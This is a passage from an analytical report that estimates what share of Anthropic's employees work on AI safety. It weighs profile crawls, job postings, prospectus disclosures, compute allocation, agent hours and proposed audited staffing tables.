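The same data also illustrate how a count can include people it shouldn't. The 5,306 profiles exceed the estimated number of employees in June by almost 1,200. Revelio Labs' totals show a similar excess, although the gap here would be smaller if Seb collected the profiles later in the year. AI Engineering reports that 15 of the engineers joined Anthropic before 2021, when it was founded. Either some people gave the wrong start date or someone garbled the figure while shortening the article.

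A crawler that searches for keywords can make larger mistakes. According to Machine Heart, roughly 20% of the engineers have security in their backgrounds, which would be about 340 people. Counting all of them as safety staff would add nearly three times as many people as Glass.ai found at Anthropic, though many may have done security work only for a previous employer. Machine Heart and AI Engineering also link the 13 philosophy graduates among the engineers to Anthropic's interest in safety. A philosophy degree may reflect a person's interests, but it doesn't show which team they joined.

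### Correcting the count

Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the people in the count who really are safety staff. Recall is the share of all the real safety staff whom the crawl found. If both are known, one can calculate the true number:

true number = count × precision ÷ recall

Suppose Glass.ai's count of 119 had a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. About 95 of those people (119 × 0.8) would actually be safety staff. They would make up 40% of all safety staff, so the total would be about 238 (95 ÷ 0.4).

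The values of 0.8 and 0.4 are illustrative, since Olson's column doesn't estimate either. The next table shows how the result changes with other values.

| Precision | Recall 0.2 | Recall 0.4 | Recall 0.6 | Recall 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 357 | 179 | 119 | 89 |
| 0.8 | 476 | 238 | 159 | 119 |
| 1.0 | 595 | 298 | 198 | 149 |

The raw count is correct when precision and recall are equal, because the number of people wrongly included then equals the number missed. If Anthropic is right that 119 is far too low, recall was much lower than precision. That is plausible even though Glass.ai searched broadly, because most engineers at Anthropic have the same title.

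An outsider with Glass.ai's list of names could estimate precision by choosing 30 of the 119 at random and checking what each one does. If 24 were safety staff, the estimate would be 0.8, but with such a small sample the real value could easily be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

Recall is harder to estimate, because it depends on people who are not on the list. The usual solution is to make a second list in a different way and see how many of its members are also on the first. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking and releasing some fish and later checking how many in a second catch have marks. For Anthropic, the second list could be current safety staff named on its safety papers. If 20 of 50 such people were also on Glass.ai's list, estimated recall would be 0.4.

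That estimate of recall would probably be too high, because authors are easier to find than colleagues who never publish. Authors' names appear on Anthropic's website, which Glass.ai says it searched. If Glass.ai found 40% of the authors but only 20% of an equally large group of other safety staff, its overall recall would be 30%, and the corrected count would be 317 instead of 238.

Precision and recall also depend on the definition of safety staff. Suppose someone crawls the profiles of the invented company of 1,000 employees and counts 60 safety staff. Of these, 22 work on alignment or interpretability, 18 on capability testing or misuse defences, and 14 on enforcement, security, policy or compliance. The other 6 do not have safety jobs.

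| Count | True size | Found by the crawl | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 | 22 | 37% | 55% |
| Middle | 90 | 40 | 67% | 44% |
| Broad | 180 | 54 | 90% | 30% |

The formula gives the right count in each row, but only with that row's precision and recall. The raw figure of 60, or 6% of employees, matches none of the three counts. Someone who measured precision against the broad count and recall against the narrow one would get 98 people, which also matches none of them.

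Glass.ai's definition seems closest to the broad count, because it covers security and harm to ordinary users as well as alignment. Olson doesn't mention fraud investigators, compliance staff or people who write policy proposals. If Glass.ai left them out, part of the difference between 119 and a broad count comes from the definition rather than from failing to find people.

### Testing a share of 20%

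The Glass.ai count can help test high claims about Anthropic's safety share, but it can't establish that share. Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026) gives a Revelio Labs estimate of 3,830 employees for the first quarter of 2026, so 4,000 is a reasonable round number for a total based on profiles. The 119 people in the Glass.ai count were therefore about 3% of staff.

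If 20% of those 4,000 people worked on safety, there would have been 800 safety staff. Glass.ai would have found only about 15% of them even if everyone it counted worked on safety, and 12% if 80% did.

The total of 4,000 is probably too high, like Revelio Labs' other totals. If the filed headcount grew steadily, Anthropic had about 3,100 employees in mid-March. If the claimed 20% of them worked on safety, that would be 620 people. Glass.ai correctly found 95, so its recall would still be about 15% after correcting both the count and the total.

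The evidence on job titles makes low recall believable, but not necessarily as low as 0.15. Suppose that 80% of safety staff have the generic title, the same share as among the engineers in Seb's analysis, and that Glass.ai found everyone whose title describes their work. If it also recognised a quarter of those with the generic title, its recall was 0.4, as in the example above. If it recognised none of them, its recall was 0.2. Recall would fall to 0.15 only if it also missed a quarter of the people with descriptive titles.

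That calculation may be too generous to Glass.ai. A title such as "software engineer" doesn't mention safety either, though it isn't generic in the sense used here. Alignment researchers may use the generic title more often than the engineers in Seb's sample, since Anthropic says it gives the same title to all research and engineering hires. If every safety researcher had the generic title, a recall of 15% would mean that Glass.ai recognised about one in seven of them. That is possible if most profiles contain very little detail. But Glass.ai looked for people with generic titles and also searched company websites and news articles, which name many of Anthropic's safety researchers.

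The broad count also includes non-technical staff, who are easier to find because their titles usually describe their work. In the invented company, 45 of the 180 people in the broad count, or a quarter, have non-technical jobs in enforcement, policy or compliance. With the same proportions, a safety staff of 800 at Anthropic would include 200 such people. If Glass.ai had found just half of them, they would account for 100 of its 119, leaving at most 19 of the 600 technical safety staff, or 3%, which is hard to believe. The argument is weaker if Glass.ai didn't count these jobs, but a 20% share based on the narrow count would be even less likely, because about a third of the technical staff would have to be doing alignment or interpretability research.

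Hiring figures suggest the same. Sci-Tech Today reports that Anthropic hired 1,948 people from January to July 2026, including 623 in technical roles. It lists 89 hires for 2026 in a category that combines policy, legal and safeguards. If 20% of the new employees were safety staff, they would number about 390. Even if all 89 counted, about 300 more would have to come from other categories, which is nearly half of the technical hires if researchers are among the 623. That is possible, but it would be surprising at a company hiring so many engineers to build and run its products.

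The 20% claim is easiest to defend if many of the people who reduce risks work outside the safety teams, as Anthropic suggested in its reply to Olson. For example, many of the employees who repaired Claude's practice tasks in April probably mention only model training in their profiles. If Anthropic has several hundred employees like this, the share could be 20% even if the profiles don't show it. Anthropic could confirm this by publishing how many there are and what they do, but outsiders have no reason to assume it.

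On the profile evidence alone, a broad safety share of about 4% to 12% is much more plausible than 20%. That range assumes a recall of 0.2 to 0.6, a precision of 0.8 and 4,000 employees. With 3,100 employees, the range is 5% to 15%. The lower recall values are guesses that favour Anthropic, because they assume Glass.ai recognised few or none of the safety staff with the generic title.

### Figures without a source

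Wiki pages give higher figures for Anthropic, either a safety share of 15% to 25% or a total of 265 safety researchers. One notes that there is "no published source". Readers can't check who counted these people, which jobs they included or when they did the count.

The numbers alone don't show how the figure of 265 was produced. If 265 people were 15% to 25% of the staff, Anthropic had between 1,060 and 1,770 employees. According to the filed totals, it was that size for about six months in 2025, roughly from February to August. But 265 is also exactly 5% of 5,300, the latest headcount (end of September 2026), so someone may have multiplied a guessed percentage by that total. The first explanation implies a share at least three times as large as the second, and both may be wrong.

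The wiki figure of 265 is close to the 238 in the worked example above, but this doesn't make either number more reliable. The 238 depends on assumed values for precision and recall, and a recall of 0.36 instead of 0.4 would have produced almost exactly 265.

Unsourced figures become harder to recognise as people repeat them. A blogger may copy the 265 from a wiki, and an AI chatbot may repeat it without a link. Another wiki editor can then cite the blogger. Readers would find the same number in three places and might take the repetition as confirmation, although nobody had counted. Glass.ai's 119 is probably too low, but Olson explained where it came from and whom it included, and printed the companies' objections. Readers can work out how far it might be wrong, which they can't do for the 265.

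## What job postings show about the direction of hiring

Profile crawls are used to look for Anthropic's current safety staff. Job postings are easier to collect because the company publishes them, but they show only which roles it wants to fill. A company with a large, stable alignment team may advertise fewer alignment jobs than one that has just decided to start a team.

Careful researchers treat hiring and staffing as separate questions. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a classifier on US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026 to estimate demand for people who build AI systems, and then estimates the size of that workforce separately.

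### The Epoch AI study

The most useful study of AI companies' hiring pages is *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), which Epoch AI published on 24 March 2026. It compares the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March with those open a year before.

Sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. They were the largest category at both companies. A large part of Anthropic's increase came from openings for technical staff who help customers start using Claude, whose share rose from 5% to 11%. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

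Denain and Hutcheson did not report a separate share for safety or say where they put Safeguards. Anthropic's 12% for research presumably includes alignment and interpretability, but it also includes people who make Claude more capable.

As sales took up a larger share of openings, the combined share of all other categories fell from 83% to 69%. If safety roles stayed the same proportion of non-sales openings, their share of all openings fell by about a sixth, for example from 12% to 10%. In that case, the number of safety openings would still have risen if Anthropic's total openings grew by more than about 20% that year.

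The study offers only limited evidence about staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. They also can't tell how many people a company will hire from each posting, since one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none.

### The count of 708 roles

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a post in Lindsay's Newsletter, gives an earlier count for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The writer had Claude Code read the companies' careers pages and sort 708 openings by function. The post is undated, but the writer did the work "over the holiday" and discusses several 2025 releases, so it probably dates from around the end of that year.

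The writer concluded that Anthropic had the most open safety roles of the three. The "Safety/Security" category combined AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, while alignment and interpretability went under "Research". The safety category therefore left out everyone in the narrow count and included engineers who protect the company's own computers. The writer noticed part of the problem, noting that OpenAI's hiring in this category was for traditional security, not AI safety.

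The measured share of sales openings also depends on how jobs are categorized. The newsletter put sales at about 40% of Anthropic's openings, but it included marketing. The GTM Newsletter's *Anthropic and OpenAI are Hiring GTM Roles More Than Anything Else*, written after Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO in June 2026, gives about 20%. In jobswithgpt's *Anthropic Hiring Trends* (2026), machine learning was the largest category in January, at 7.1% of 310 openings, because sales jobs were split among several categories. Three of these, "Enterprise Sales And Account Management", "Account Executive" and "Sales", add up to 13.5%. The data can also contain duplicates, according to the site.

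### Counting Anthropic's own listings

Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed 409 open roles on 7 March 2026 and 436 on 23 April. Both versions list the roles department by department, but without headings. A limited web search in late November 2026 found no later complete copy of the careers board, so this report has no current count.

The table groups listings by the team or subject in the job title. A Safeguards job counts as defence against catastrophic misuse if its title mentions a weapon, biology, cyber threats or "frontier" risks, or suggests that the person builds or attacks the protective filters. The table leaves out fellows, societal impacts researchers and IT support.

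| Type of listing | 7 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 7 | 7 |
| Frontier Red Team | 4 | 3 |
| Defence against catastrophic misuse | 10 | 10 |
| Other Safeguards jobs | 12 | 16 |
| Security | 26 | 23 |
| Compliance and safety law | 3 | 1 |
| **Narrow count** | 7 (1.7%) | 7 (1.6%) |
| **Middle count** | 21 (5.1%) | 20 (4.6%) |
| **Broad count** | 62 (15.2%) | 60 (13.8%) |
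| Sales department | 128 (31.3%) | 155 (35.6%) |
| All listings | 409 | 436 |

The March figure for sales matches Epoch AI's 31%, which suggests that the departments in the table are about right. By late April Anthropic was advertising 27 more sales jobs, but its safety listings had hardly changed. The small falls in the safety percentages mean little, because moving a few jobs between categories would reverse them. For example, if the middle count included the six other Safeguards engineers who may maintain the filters' software and data, the April figure would rise from 20 to 26, or 6%.

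Safeguards and security, which the newsletter combined, had 49 listings in April, or 11%. Safeguards alone had 26, or 6%. Safeguards, alignment, interpretability and the Frontier Red Team, without security, had 36, or 8%. A headline about safety hiring could use any of these figures.

Department labels don't solve the problem. Anthropic's advertisement for *Privacy Research Engineer, Safeguards* puts the job in the "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" department, but both versions of the board list it among research jobs. The April board also has no public policy or recruiting jobs, although the March board had about 25. Anthropic may have closed them all, or the saved copy may be incomplete. Adding 25 listings to the April total would lower the broad share to 13%.

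The number of listings can differ from the number of vacancies. In April Anthropic advertised for French-, Portuguese- and Spanish-speaking salespeople in both London and Dublin, which made six listings for what may have been three jobs. A single listing for engineers who work with customers covered six American cities. Two of the seven alignment and interpretability listings were marked "Expression of Interest", which usually means a company is collecting names without a particular vacancy to fill.

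### The July openings

In July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for work on preventing AI misuse, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). That is more than the 26 Safeguards listings in April, though Axios may have defined the category differently.

The 32 openings are hard to turn into a share because job trackers disagree about Anthropic's total. In June, hotfix.jobs showed 627 open jobs at the company, while another tracker's page, titled *Anthropic*, showed 379. The 32 openings would be 5% of the first total and 8% of the second.

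The article also reports that Anthropic says it employs "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety, which is closer to a headcount than the 60 research teams that CBS reported. If Anthropic grew steadily, it had about 4,300 employees in mid-July, so 200 safety staff would be 5% of the total and 900 would be 21%. The company didn't say which jobs it meant.

### How a hiring share moves a staff share

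New employees change the safety share only gradually, because they join the people already there:

new share = (existing safety staff + safety hires) ÷ (existing staff + all hires)

Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, of whom 10%, or 400, work on safety. It hires 1,300 people, and 6% of them, or 78, join the safety staff. It now has 478 safety staff out of 5,300 employees, or 9.0%. The safety share of new hires is four points below the old safety share of staff, but the share of staff falls by only one point because the new hires make up about a quarter of the 5,300.

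The more a company grows, the closer the safety share of its staff moves to the safety share of its hires. Anthropic grew from about 1,960 employees in September 2025 to 5,300 a year later. With the same starting share of 10% and the same 6% share of hires, its safety share would have fallen to 7.5%, since new employees would have made up 63% of the total.

Anthropic's junior technical staff are an example of this lag. According to figures NDTV reports, their share of technical hires fell by 18 percentage points, but their share of all technical staff fell by only 7. Promotions must explain some of the fall in their share of staff, because a junior engineer who becomes senior leaves the junior group but stays at the company.

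The same calculation gives a rough figure for alignment and interpretability. The outside estimate for these teams in September 2025 was 40 full-time equivalents, or 2.0% of staff. If 1.6% of the 3,340 people Anthropic added over the next year had joined them, in line with the April listings, the teams would have grown to about 94 people, and their share of staff would have fallen only slightly, to 1.8%. But the starting figure was probably too low. If the real share was 4%, the same hiring would have reduced it to about 2.5%.

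### Why the inference can fail

The calculation assumes that safety jobs make up the same share of listings as of new hires. One reason they may not is that companies keep some listings open for a long time and hire from them repeatedly. Recruiters call these listings "evergreen". Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) seems to be one. Anthropic first published it on 9 October 2025 and updated it on 21 August 2026, more than ten months later. By comparison, the job site Jobera's page *Anthropic* gave an average listing time of 18 days in May 2026.

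A count of job listings on a single day overrepresents those that stay open longest. Suppose a company posts 100 jobs a month, 6 of them in safety. If the safety listings stay open for 60 days and the others for 18, about 12 safety jobs and 56 others will be open on a typical day. Safety would then make up 18% of open listings but only 6% of new ones. The count can also understate safety hiring, since a company may hire ten safety engineers through one listing kept open all year, which still counts as one job.

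Jobs also disappear for reasons that outsiders can't see. On 22 May Jobera counted 393 open positions at Anthropic, with 95 new listings and 147 closed ones that month, so openings were falling while the company grew quickly. Anthropic presumably filled some of the 147 and may have cancelled others. A Red Team Engineer job in Safeguards was on the March board but not the April one, and *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) appeared as a new listing on 10 July. The company may have wanted a second engineer, lost the first or never found one.

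Turnover can change the safety share even when the listings are an accurate guide to hiring. If 300 of the 1,300 hires in the example above replace people who left, the company ends up with 5,000 employees instead of 5,300. The safety share is still about 9.0% if 30 of the people who left worked on safety, but it falls to 8.4% if 60 did. An outsider would see the same 1,300 jobs in the postings in both cases.

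Lindsay's Newsletter warns that job postings miss people hired through private contacts or acquisitions. It notes that OpenAI had an alignment team but no public openings for it. Referrals probably matter more in alignment research than in sales, because the field is small and many of its senior people know one another. If so, postings understate safety's share of hiring.

Internal transfers could matter even more. In the example of 5,300 employees, moving 52 people from product work to safety would bring the safety share back to 10%. April's temporary transfer of product engineers involved almost three times as many people. Such moves may become more common, since the company advertised in March for someone to run an internal mobility programme.

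Fixed-term programmes are another way into safety work. Anthropic recently invited professors, company founders and senior engineers to apply for a paid residency of six weeks to six months, with a deadline of 22 November 2026. Applicants don't need experience in machine learning, and the mentors include the heads of three alignment teams. Two listings, one for the United States and one for Britain, cover all the residents. Anthropic wants every resident to be ready for full-time AI research by the end, at Anthropic or elsewhere, so some may join its alignment teams without applying for an alignment job.

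## What Anthropic reports to investors and evaluators, and what could be verified

Outsiders count profiles, papers and job postings because Anthropic doesn't publish a safety headcount. Its stock market listing requires it to tell investors more about its business, and it has promised to let outside evaluators see some of its internal data. Neither has led to a safety headcount so far.

### What the prospectus contains

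The prospectus gives a total of about 5,300 employees and several figures for how much they produce. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Investors can use these figures to judge whether the company can grow faster than its headcount, but the figures don't show what anyone was working on.

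The draft that Reuters reviewed in September also left out how much Anthropic had spent on safety research and described the returns on that spending as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The draft warned that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, which makes the omission more awkward. It gave $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, without a separate amount for safety experiments.

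News reports on the public version of 26 October mention no safety headcount or safety budget either. Reporters may have missed a figure in the nearly 440-page document, but many of them were looking for this kind of detail.

US disclosure rules help explain the gap. Under rules revised in 2020, a company must state how many people it employs and describe the workforce measures its managers use to run the business, if those measures are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about them. A company can lawfully leave out a safety headcount that it doesn't consider material. The omission may mean that Anthropic's managers don't use such a number, or only that its lawyers considered it immaterial.

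### Why a filed number would carry more weight

If the prospectus had said that 15% of Anthropic's staff worked on safety when the real figure was 5%, people who bought the shares could sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers untrue statements of material fact. The company would be liable even if it had made an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares would also be liable unless they had checked the statement with reasonable care. Lawyers and bankers therefore ask for the records behind a number before it goes into a prospectus.

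If Dario Amodei gave the same false figure in an interview, investors would usually have to rely on rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. They would have to prove that he knew the figure was false or was reckless about it, and that it caused their losses. A phrase like "safety-first" carries even less legal risk, since courts tend to assume that no reasonable investor relies on general praise of a company.

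The legal protection has limits. Investors who sued would have to show that the safety share mattered to people buying the stock, which is harder than showing that revenue did. A company could also define safety staff very broadly, publish the definition and report an accurate figure. Readers could trust that figure as a broad count, but they could not learn from it how many people did alignment research.

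### Safety's share of computing power

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported how it had divided the computing power it used for AI research and development in one sample week, 13 to 20 July. About 6% of that computing power went to safety work, and the share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Other reports disagree about what the 12% means. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg, reports that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12% as the share of research computing that AI-driven research used, which would not be a measure of safety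 work.

The Reuters reading is the most likely, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and The Indian Express all give the same one. Business Today also reports that Anthropic called both figures conservative estimates of safety work, which doesn't fit EconoTimes' explanation of the 12%.

On that reading, 6% is the figure for Anthropic's research as a whole and 12% is the figure for AI-driven work alone, so the two are not the ends of a range. Together they also limit safety's share of the remaining research. If AI-driven work used a fifth of the computing power, safety's share of the rest was 4.5%. If it used two-fifths, safety's share of the rest was 2%. AI-driven work can't have used more than half, because 12% of half is already 6% of the total.

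According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the safety category includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, which is closest to the middle count. The 6% presumably excludes the computing power used by the filters that screen customers' requests, because those filters run as part of the product.

Anthropic counted computing that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so a looser rule would put the safety share above 6%. The sample covers only one week, and a large training run that week would have lowered the share. Anthropic says it expects the numbers would shift if AI companies agreed to slow down.

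Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of it had gone to research and the July week was typical, safety work would have cost about $540 million. The real amount was lower because much of the money paid for running Claude for customers. If half went to research, safety work cost about $270 million.

### Why the computing share can't stand in for a staff share

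Business Today reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. An interpretability researcher may spend a week studying a few activity patterns in a finished model, while a small group training the next model may use thousands of chips.

In the invented company of 1,000 employees, safety's share of staff can be much larger than its share of computing power. Suppose that 210 employees train models and that each uses seven times as much computing power as each of the 90 people in the middle count. Safety then has 30% of the 300 research staff and 9% of all employees, but uses 6% of the research computing. Suppose a second company of 1,000 employees also has 300 research staff, who all use the same amount of computing power. If 18 of them work on safety, safety has 1.8% of all employees and also uses 6% of the research computing.

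Anthropic could resemble either company. To convert its computing share into a staff share, an outsider would need to know how much computing power a typical safety researcher uses compared with a typical colleague in model training. Anthropic hasn't published that ratio.

### Counting the work of agents

AI agents at Anthropic began working more hours than employees in March 2026, according to Financial Express, and by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

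The published ratio of agent hours to employee hours depends on which agents one counts. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, they worked about 5 million hours a week. If Anthropic grew steadily, it had roughly 4,700 employees that month, who would have worked 188,000 hours a week at 40 hours each. This gives about 27 agent hours for each employee hour, more than four times the published ratio.

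The amount of work done in an agent hour is also uncertain. Financial Express reports that agents in interactive Claude sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. The share of those sessions that employees devote to managing other agents and checking their work rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A safety researcher with 20 agents may therefore do much less than 20 times the work of a researcher with one.

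Calculating safety's share of labour would require counting agent hours and deciding how much each one is worth. In the next table, the invented company's 90 safety staff use 10 agent hours for every hour they work themselves, and the 210 people who train models use 20.

| Value of an agent hour, compared with a person's hour | Safety's share of research labour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| One tenth | 22% |
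| One half | 19% |

Every row has 90 safety staff, but their share of labour falls because the model trainers use agents more heavily. If both groups used the same number of agent hours per employee hour, the share would be 30% whatever an agent hour was worth, so the most useful thing Anthropic could publish here is that ratio for each group.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, and how much of the spending on AI research goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people. Chan and colleagues ask whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. Anthropic's automation index gives a single figure for all its AI research. Claude "leads" 26% of that research, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Separate indexes for safety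 and capability work would help answer Chan and colleagues' question.

A staff count can miss a lot of safety work, such as monitoring done by software. Software checks every action by the agents on the internal platform before it happens. According to Mint, a second system reviews their activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 go to a person. The team that reads those 50 and maintains the software might be small, but employees could not check a billion decisions a month without the software.

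### Evaluators inside the company

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recently had unusual access to Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR's researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. They studied the speed of research, not staffing.

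METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

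That defence is reasonable for details of how Anthropic speeds up its research. It would be much weaker for a count of alignment researchers, since knowing the number wouldn't help a rival build a better model. The arrangement with METR suggests a compromise in which an evaluator could examine a confidential list of safety staff and publish only the totals and whether the list supported them.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. It has promised them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics such as the three Anthropic published in September, none of which covers staffing.

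Evaluators could still ask about staff as part of safety practices, for example whether enough people review the cases that the monitoring software escalates. But Anthropic's risk assessment teams may not need to see personnel records, so evaluators with equal access might not see them either. thezvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic will go ahead with the evaluators on its own but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

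The case for independent checks holds even if one trusts Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders with secure access to non-public information should verify developers' safety claims, so the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework". Anthropic itself has written that transparency alone is insufficient and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims. A claim about safety staffing would be one of the easier claims to verify.

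### What the laws reach

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and govern these processes internally. It doesn't require them to disclose how many people do this work, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic falsely claimed that a fifth of its staff worked on preventing catastrophes, the state could argue that it broke this rule.

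New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the California model. Its safety duties cover risks, procedures and incidents, but don't require a staff table.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, which could bring an independent auditor into Anthropic every year. An auditor checking whether a developer has followed its own safety plan has to count staff only if the plan includes a staffing commitment, such as a promise to keep a certain number of people on classifier maintenance. Without one, a developer could pass the audit while the share of its staff working on safety remained unknown.

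The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing safety staffing. Under its safety chapter, management at companies that sign it, including Anthropic, should oversee whether the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate resources, including human, financial and computing resources. The code doesn't set a number for "appropriate" or require companies to publish a headcount. But the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, can request information from them, so it could ask Anthropic how many people it assigns to managing these risks, though the answer would probably remain confidential.

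### The smallest disclosure that would settle the question

Proposals for auditing computing power offer a starting point. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In its example, 64% of computing power goes to research to make models more capable, 4% to other research and 4% to the classifiers that protect the product. The other research is about 6% of research computing, and together with the classifiers it is 8% of all computing. Because the company would publish the breakdown, readers could calculate whichever share they preferred.

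Computing use is hard to audit. Dean and Larsen's longer version of the proposal (2026) would have companies log each task and the chip hours it used, and estimates that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error would be larger than the 4% that goes to other research in the example. Staff numbers are easier to audit because a payroll already lists every employee once, so only the sorting of employees into functions is open to dispute.

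Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same sorting problem with computing power. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else, because companies could relabel their projects to get around a limit. That rule would also suit a staff count, since a company that wants a high safety share has the same incentive to relabel work. But they also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible, and doing that in a staff count would wrongly leave out policy specialists and researchers who mostly think and write.

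A sufficient disclosure would be one table with a date, a one-line definition of each function and a total that matches the headcount in the company's filings. Each employee would be counted once, under their main job. The numbers here are for the invented company, and its 10 researchers who study AI's effects on society are listed separately from its other staff.

| Function | Whom it includes | Employees | Of whom technical |
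|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Researchers who study whether models do what developers intend | 25 | 25 |
| Interpretability | Researchers who study models' internal computations | 15 | 15 |
| Capability testing | Testers of dangerous abilities | 20 | 20 |
| Misuse defences | Builders of protections against catastrophic misuse | 30 | 30 |
| Enforcement | Staff who apply the usage policy | 35 | 15 |
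| Security | Staff who protect models and systems | 30 | 30 |
| Safety policy | Writers of policy proposals | 10 | 0 |
| Compliance | Staff who check that the company obeys safety rules | 15 | 0 |
| Societal research | Researchers on AI's effects on people and the economy | 10 | 10 |
| Model training | Staff who make models more capable, or serve safety and capability equally | 210 | 210 |
| All other staff | Product, sales and administration | 600 | 205 |
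| Total | | 1,000 | 560 |

Readers can use these rows to calculate the narrow, middle and broad counts as shares of all staff or of technical staff. They can add 10 if they count societal research as safety work, and subtract 35 if they don't count enforcement. Fellows and contractors would need a separate line below the total, because they are not employees.

The auditor would compare the total with the payroll, then draw names at random and look at each person's recent work. This would show whether the company has exaggerated the safety rows or missed safety staff in the other rows, as Anthropic said Glass.ai had. If the auditor draws 60 of the 820 employees outside the safety rows and finds no safety staff among them, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 820 are misclassified. But 5% would be 41 people, more than the entire narrow count. With 300 names and the same result,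 the limit falls to about 1%, or eight people. It would make sense to draw many of those names from model training, where a safety researcher is most likely to be.

Anthropic already has most of the data the table requires, since its employment records separate technical employees from the rest. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company thinks any frontier developer could reproduce its automation index using the developer's own data and a third party to validate the result. A staff table would be easier for rivals to produce than that index, and publishing it every six months with the same definitions would also show whether safety staff were keeping up with the company's growth.
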